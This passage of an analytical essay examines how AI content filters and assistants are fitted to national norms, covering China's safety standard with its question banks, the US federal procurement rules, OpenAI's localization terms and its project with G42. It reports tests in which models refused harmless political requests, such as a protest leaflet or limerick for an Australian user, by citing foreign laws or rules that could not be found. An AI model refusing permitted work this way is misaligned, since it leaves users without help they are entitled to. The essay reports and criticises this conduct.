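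Tasawong and colleagues' first study suggests that a policy works better on a model already trained on local text. They told three general models to consider the relevant country's norms when judging requests in regional languages. The score rose by 7.3 points for a model trained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text, but fell by 2.7 for Llama 3.3 and 1.5 for GPT-4o. The instruction was short and named no specific norms, so a detailed policy might have helped the other two more. Still, a model can't follow an instruction to respect Thai norms without information about what people in Thailand find offensive.

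For most countries, combining training on local text with a written policy looks more sensible than using either alone. Training can teach a filter slang, mixed languages and indirect insults, which change fairly slowly and are hard to write down as rules. A policy can cover laws, elections and the limits of political discussion, which people can state in words and may need to update quickly. A country with no labelled data could start with a policy in whichever language gives the best results, publish it in the languages its people speak, and collect the filter's mistakes as training examples.

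Either way, the operator has to decide what to do when people in the country disagree. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that people agreed with each other least when they judged situations from their own country, perhaps because they knew more about the exceptions. Tasawong and colleagues' annotators disagreed about whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe. Insulting the royal family is a crime in Thailand, but the researchers describe criticism as legal, though inappropriate to some people. They labelled items without a clear majority "sensitive", but the three filters they examined closely usually classified such items as safe or harmful with high confidence.

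Chu and colleagues left such cases out. They dropped about a fifth of the forum texts that annotators had read (420 of 2,009) because the annotators were unsure or the text did not fit the criteria. This gave the filter cleaner examples to learn from, but the test can't show how TWGuard treats some of the requests Taiwanese people are most likely to disagree about. An operator could keep those texts as a separate test and check that the filter passes most of them to the model, which can at least explain both sides.

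## Who sets the limits and how far they may go

A filter's policy can restrict political speech as easily as insults, so it matters who writes the policy. Usually a government or a company does, and they don't always ask the public first (the section on finding out what a society values describes ways of asking). China tests models with questions about officially forbidden content. The United States sets conditions for the models its federal agencies buy. The United Arab Emirates has worked with OpenAI on its own version of a model, and OpenAI has published terms that limit what any government can get from the company.

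### China's question banks

Under regulations from 2023, known as the Interim Measures, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold the "core socialist values". These are twelve official values, such as patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, and they are too general to test a model against. A national standard turns them into forbidden content, test questions and pass marks. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on November 1, 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

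- eight violations of the core socialist values, including inciting subversion, harming the national image, undermining national unity, and spreading pornography or "false and harmful information"
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, region or gender
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation
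- two failures in sensitive services such as medicine: answers that are badly wrong and answers that are no help

Few governments would object to most of this list. But it also prohibits content that harms the national image, which an accurate report of a food scandal can do. The last of the eight political items covers anything else the law prohibits, so the list can grow without an amendment. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* analyses an earlier draft and finds that the draft's prohibitions largely matched China's existing rules for online content.

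The limits apply from the start of training. A developer has to sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". For the finished model, the standard describes three tests:

| What the test measures | Minimum size of question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for people to check, 1,000 for software | At least 90% |
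| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% |

The third test checks that a model doesn't refuse too many questions. It must include at least 20 questions on each of China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't comply by having its model refuse everything political. But the answers still have to avoid the 31 risks. Together, the tests push companies to have their models discuss these subjects in an officially acceptable way. Such answers can mislead a user more than a refusal, which at least shows the user that a limit exists.

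A bank of 2,000 test questions needs only 50 on each kind of discrimination, so a model that gave a sexist answer to every question about gender would lose about 2.5 percentage points and could still pass comfortably. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this. The standard also suggests using test questions to improve the model before testing it again, but Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near copies of a test improved the score without making a model behave much better elsewhere. Developers must update the question banks at least once a month, which helps if the new questions cover new situations.

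Providers must monitor what users type and announce that they will suspend anyone who repeatedly enters illegal or unhealthy material. A model that runs on a phone must check its output against a list of keywords, keep safety logs, and receive updates when the phone is online.

It is hard to know how strictly the authorities enforce all this. A catalogue entry classes the standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, as recommended, not compulsory. However, the standard supports the filing and registration of AI services, so a company that wants to operate in China probably can't ignore it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's text into English. In a note to the translation, it doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

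### American rules for government purchases

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means a model should be nonpartisan, and its developer should not deliberately build in ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

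Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing. The guidance contains no question bank and no pass mark. Agencies must ask a seller for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model
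- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency can ask for more information if it needs to, including the model's system prompt, the types of output its filters block, and results from paired prompts on political subjects. A tester might request a speech praising a Republican and the same speech praising a Democrat, then compare the two. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

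The order itself was more pointed than the guidance, giving "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of ideological bias, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had described such policies as the order's main target. The guidance uses the word "woke" only in the order's title, and Axios compares the guidance to the way the government handles high-risk contracts. Still, a company reading both documents has more reason to fear a complaint about one side's ideas than about the other's, and the guidance doesn't define a neutral answer to a disputed question.

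The rules cover only models that federal agencies buy, so a private American can use a model with any outlook. They don't apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them there too. But if a developer finds it easier to maintain one model than two, the rules could also change the answers people get in other countries.

Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the guidance as in force until December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it. Agencies can also ask sellers about any changes they made to a model to comply with another government's regulations. An American official might therefore learn about changes made for the Emirates that an Emirati user could not discover.

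### A ChatGPT for the Emirates

On February 6, 2026, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi, to adapt ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. People familiar with the work said the new version would fit the local language, political outlook and restrictions on speech. OpenAI officials said it was for the government's own use.

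One anonymous source who had worked on the project told Albergotti that the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The parties were still working out the details, and this account doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed.

A version for officials could still affect the public. A civil servant might use it to summarise a complaint against a ministry or draft a school lesson on the country's history, and the people who received the summary or lesson would not know how OpenAI had tuned the model. Albergotti reports that OpenAI makes such a version by further training an existing model rather than training a new one. As the section on steering explained, outsiders can't inspect the effects of training as directly as they can read a system prompt.

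OpenAI also had a financial reason to be accommodating. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, had bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to raise another $50 billion.

OpenAI and the Emirates have since grown closer. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes agreements signed around the start of November, including a five-year deal with Inception42, a G42 company, to spread OpenAI's technology through government, business and education. Another project turns regulations into a form that software can apply, to help officials check permit applications. The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports that this project is so far one pilot, on food imports. Neither report mentions a ChatGPT tuned to the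 country's political outlook, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced its release.

In the food pilot, the system links each assessment to the regulation behind it, and an official makes the final decision. An importer who loses a permit can therefore find out which rule led to the loss. A political line trained into a model could not be traced in this way, because no regulation would specify which facts about the monarchy to emphasise.

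### What OpenAI agrees to change

On the day Albergotti's report appeared, OpenAI published its terms for adapting models to countries. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) presents localization as a service for the many countries that can't build a leading model themselves. An early example is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods.

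Some limits, which OpenAI calls red lines, apply to every use of its models. For example, OpenAI will not allow its models to enable terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, to manipulate people, or to erode their participation in civic life. For products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also promises that localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI promises to tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. It also promises to identify anything ChatGPT has added.

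Suppose a country bans the publication of opinion polls in the week before an election, and a voter asks ChatGPT who is ahead. Under these terms, ChatGPT could describe the candidates and explain that it has left out poll results because the law forbids publishing them, but it could not claim that there were no polls. The voter would then know that the figures exist and could look for them elsewhere or object to the law.

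Changes of tone are usually harmless. For example, Emiratis generally call the water off their coast the Arabian Gulf and Iranians call it the Persian Gulf, and a local version could use the local name. The balance of facts is harder to check, because an answer made up entirely of true statements can still mislead by what it puts first or leaves out. OpenAI doesn't explain in the policy how it measures balance. Outside testers could ask the local and global versions the same questions and have people from several countries list the facts in each answer without knowing which version produced it.

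One of the gaps in the promises could cover the Emirati project. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an October edition of the company's charter, applied the promises about localization and transparency to products sold directly to consumers. It encouraged developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow them, but did not require them to. A version made for a government's own staff looks more like an organisation's subscription than a consumer product. If OpenAI treated it that way, the red lines would apply, but the promise not to change the balance of facts might not.

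The charter also allowed localization to override its binding rules, but only "as it relates to legal compliance". The policy works well for laws that require an omission, but neither document explains what ChatGPT would do if a law required it to assert something false or prohibited the notice, as a government could do to hide its censorship.

OpenAI revised the charter on October 29, 2026, but the terms appear to remain in place. The October 2025 text listed the promise about localization under the red-line principles, and thezvi, who compared the new version with an earlier one, found those principles unchanged. Infobae reports that objectivity is still one of the firmer rules, although users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint. The model should not infer such a request from what it thinks a person would like to hear. In an example thezvi quotes, when a user who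 once called themselves a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, the model should report what both supporters and critics say.

That rule protects users from a slant they didn't ask for. But a government agency that builds an application on OpenAI's models counts as a developer and could request a viewpoint on behalf of users who never see the request. thezvi also found that the explanation of the charter's highest-level rules now puts more emphasis on not violating applicable laws. This might help a government with restrictive laws, though the effect is hard to predict.

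| | China's standard | US purchasing rules | OpenAI's localization policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI services for the public | Models that federal agencies buy | OpenAI's consumer products, with red lines for all uses |
| Main limit | 31 forbidden kinds of content | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | No change to the balance of facts |
| Main check | Question banks with pass marks | Sellers' documents and users' reports | Notices in affected answers |
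| Updates | Keywords weekly, questions monthly | Expires in December 2027 unless extended | OpenAI can revise it at any time |

### The case for local control

A society that doesn't set its own limits is left with a foreign company's decisions about what counts as harm. American companies decide how their assistants discuss religion with people in Jakarta, who can't vote those companies out. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges part of this problem, explaining that OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own idea of what is good for society. When OpenAI surveyed people about its charter, it wrote that no single institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone, but its own staff made the final decisions.

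Foreign governments can also interfere. In June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended access to Anthropic's newest models. US purchasing rules may also influence models that the rest of the world uses. Building a national model only partly avoids this influence, since regional models can still reflect American values.

Laws also differ for good reasons. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but generally protected speech in the United States. Germany's elected parliament passed that law in light of the country's history, and German courts can review it. An American company that refused to respect it in Germany would be replacing a democratic decision with its own. Countries also differ on gambling advertisements, assisted dying and what newspapers may report about a trial, and in many cases neither side is clearly wrong.

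This argument supports a country's authority over services offered to people within its borders, but not over conversations in other countries. In practice, though, restrictions seem to spread across borders. In July 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions for Meta, published tests of ten models from six American and Chinese companies. The Insider's *ИИ реже критикует власти стран, где есть законы, ограничивающие свободу слова* reports that the researchers sent every request from Australia. They asked for critical material, such as protest slogans and mocking limericks, about governments and leaders in ten countries. Five of these countries restrict political speech (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five are more liberal (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

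On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about restrictive countries and 14 percent of requests about liberal ones. They refused 45 percent of requests about China. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a leaflet for a protest against the king of Thailand, citing the laws that protect him, though an Australian user would not normally have to obey those laws. Some models cited rules that the researchers could not find.

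The results don't show that any government asked for this. Developers may have trained the models to be careful about users' safety, and criticising the Thai king is riskier than criticising the British prime minister. The models cited safety when they advised against joining protests in restrictive countries. But safety is a poor reason to refuse to write a limerick for someone in Sydney. A company that limits its models to comply with a local law should apply the limit only where the law applies, and tell users about it.

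### Governments, majorities and facts

A government that asks for limits may not be expressing its people's wishes. The UAE monarchy's political line, for example, is not evidence of what Emiratis value. The roughly forty organisations that drafted China's standard were state bodies, universities and other research institutes, and companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. None represented users. An elected government has a better claim to speak for its people, but it usually speaks for the side that won. Many Americans, for instance, support the diversity policies that their president calls a bias in his order.

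A government's request still deserves some weight. Only governments can make laws, and a company that ignored every government it considered undemocratic would be taking on a great deal of political power. But a company should treat a law differently from a government's wish. It can ask the government to identify the law behind a request and, if the government justifies the request by what its people value, to publish the evidence. A survey could support a request to reflect public opinion on family duties, but it could support a request to praise the ruling family only if respondents were free to answer honestly.

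Even an accurate survey isn't enough to justify a limit, because majorities can harm minorities. Suppose 80 percent of a country's adults think an assistant should never discuss homosexuality, and a gay seventeen-year-old asks where to get an HIV test. Blocking the answer could endanger the teenager's health, while allowing it would barely affect the majority, who take no part in the conversation. Counting votes ignores this difference in how much people are affected, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' college grant example showed. The majority's preference is also partly about how other people should live, which Gabriel identified as a weakness of using preferences as the target of alignment.

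Some members of the majority would reply that such conversations do harm them, by changing the society their children grow up in. Many accepted laws, including limits on gambling, rely on similar reasoning. But a gambling law restricts everyone roughly equally, while a ban on discussing homosexuality falls mostly on one group and can cut its members off from help. A majority therefore has a good claim to choose an assistant's defaults, such as how formally it addresses people or which view of family duty it mentions first. It has a much weaker claim to withhold information that a minority needs to stay safe or use its legal rights.

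A rule against insulting minorities doesn't solve this problem either. China's standard prohibits discrimination by ethnicity and belief, which probably prevents some abuse. But it also prohibits undermining national unity, which could cover a minority's complaints about how the state treats it. Keyword filtering adds to the risk. The standard calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. A filter that relied on such a list couldn't distinguish an ethnic insult from a victim's report of it, so it could silence the people it was meant to protect. Filters that judge whole sentences make similar mistakes, as shown by the political requests that Qwen3Guard blocked in the Taiwanese test.

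Facts also limit local control. The relevant facts vary by country, since a caller in Madrid needs the Spanish emergency number, but whether a vaccine works or how many people died in a flood does not depend on the nationality of the person who asks. The documents differ in how clearly they make this distinction. OpenAI's policy protects the substance of facts everywhere, and the American principle of truth-seeking calls for accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard calls on developers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Scientific knowledge and mainstream perception can conflict, for instance when most people trust a traditional remedy that trials have shown to be useless.

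A state can legitimately require a model to withhold some true information, such as a rape victim's name or a method for making a nerve agent, but it can't legitimately require the model to say something false. If users are told about an omission, it leaves their other beliefs intact, whereas a false statement from an otherwise reliable source can mislead them for years.

### Human rights as a minimum

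Companies need a standard for deciding which government requests to refuse, and human rights are the most widely accepted one. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions. Most states have since joined treaties based on it. OpenAI's charter calls human rights "paramount", and several of its red lines, such as those on torture, forced labour and persecution, cover acts that also violate human rights law.

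For speech, the most useful text is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty from 1966. It protects freedom of expression but lets a state restrict it under three conditions:

1. The restriction has a basis in law.
2. It serves a listed purpose: protecting other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
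3. It is necessary for that purpose.

These conditions help determine whether a state may use filters to restrict political speech. A ban on publishing polls in the last week before an election could well pass, because it is a law, arguably aims to protect voters' rights, and lasts only a week. A rule against harming the national image would be hard to justify, because a country's image is not on the list of purposes. A wish for a chatbot to follow the monarchy's political line would fail the first condition unless a law required it. The conditions also suggest that a filter should block no more than the law bans. If a law bans calls to violence at protests and a filter blocks all discussion of protests, the state can't defend the extra blocking as necessary.

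Critics reply that this minimum is contested. China has signed the Covenant but has not ratified it, and the Emirates have not joined. Liberal democracies also disagree about its content. Article 20 requires states to prohibit incitement to hatred, but when the United States ratified the treaty, it refused any duty to restrict speech its constitution protects. "Public morals" is also vague enough for two governments to apply it to the same text about homosexuality and reach opposite conclusions. Leibo and colleagues' warning also applies to this minimum, since they argue that even minimal principles reflect the assumptions of the culture they come from.

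The objection is strongest against a long and detailed list of rights. For example, a developer that treated every European court decision on privacy as universal would be exporting European law. The objection is much weaker against a short list of prohibitions on torture, slavery and persecution, because few governments openly claim a right to do these things, even if they do them. It also matters who is objecting. A government that refuses to join a treaty shows that it doesn't want to be bound, but the people in its prisons might disagree.

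Agreement on the words would still leave open who interprets them. A court or a United Nations committee can sometimes hear a case against a state that breaks the Covenant, but OpenAI alone decides whether a change requested by a government would amount to persecution or manipulation. That government may be a customer or have links to an investor. OpenAI could make these decisions easier to trust by publishing each government's request, the law behind it, and whether it agreed, and by letting an outside panel review the hardest cases. China and the Emirates might refuse to deal with the company on those terms, and its willingness to lose their business would be a fair test of how much weight it gives to the word "paramount".

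Company policies also can't fully control which models people use. Albergotti expects governments to find models harder to control than social media, because people can run small open-weight models on their phones, and dissidents could share versions trained to question their rulers. China's rules for models on phones may work for products from registered companies, but they would do little to stop people from copying model files from friends. Anyone who removes a government's restrictions from a model can also remove its protections against serious harm, so very strict political limits may drive some users towards models with no limits.

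### Limits that people can revise

Societies revise their values partly through arguments for changing the law, so a limit that blocks such arguments can preserve an opinion that people would otherwise have given up. For example, sex between men was a crime in England until 1967. Suppose people there had written letters with an AI assistant in 1957, and its filter had treated any favourable mention of homosexuality as encouraging a crime. The filter would have followed the law and probably most people's opinion, but it would also have blocked letters asking members of Parliament to change the law.

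A limit can stay fixed even when the tools that enforce it are updated often. China's standard requires new keywords every week and new test questions every month, but the aim is to keep up with new ways of expressing forbidden ideas, which can make the existing limit more effective. To revise the limit itself, someone has to ask whether it should exist at all, and the people it restricts need some part in the answer.

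An expiry date forces that question to come up, because a limit's supporters then have to persuade the authorities to renew it and may need to show what it has achieved. Otherwise, its opponents have to persuade the authorities to remove it. The American guidance expires after two years, which is sensible for a field that changes quickly. But the director of the budget office can extend it without consulting anyone, and the executive order behind it has no end date. An expiry date is more useful if renewal requires a public vote or hearing and if the operator has to publish figures beforehand, such as how many requests the limit blocked and how many of those blocks specialists judged to be mistakes.

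Individual appeals can reveal problems much sooner. Chinese providers must offer a channel for complaints and set a time limit for handling them. American agencies must let their staff report biased answers, and sellers must accept feedback. ChatGPT's notices at least tell users that something was left out for legal reasons, so they know there is something to complain about. But these complaints all go to the organisation that runs the model or the agency that bought it. A user suspended by a Chinese provider would have to convince that provider, which may fear the regulator more than losing one user.

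A better appeal would go to a reviewer independent of both the government and the company, such as an ombudsman or a court. The reviewer would need to see the blocked request, the rule and the reason for the block. Most users won't bother to appeal, and members of a persecuted minority may be afraid to identify themselves. The reviewer should therefore also examine a random sample of blocked requests, with extra samples from minority languages and from regions where minorities live. If many of the blocks in one region are mistakes, the operator can correct the rule for everyone there without waiting for complaints.

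How easily a limit can be revised also depends on where it is in the system. A written instruction is much easier to change than training, which may also have altered the model's answers on related subjects. Governments and companies should keep contested limits, such as those on political speech, in a filter or a written instruction with a date on it. They should use training for limits that a society is very unlikely to want to reverse, such as refusing to help with a nerve agent.

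A limit should always leave people free to argue against it. For example, a filter can block instructions for organising an illegal strike and still let a worker draft a petition to legalise strikes.
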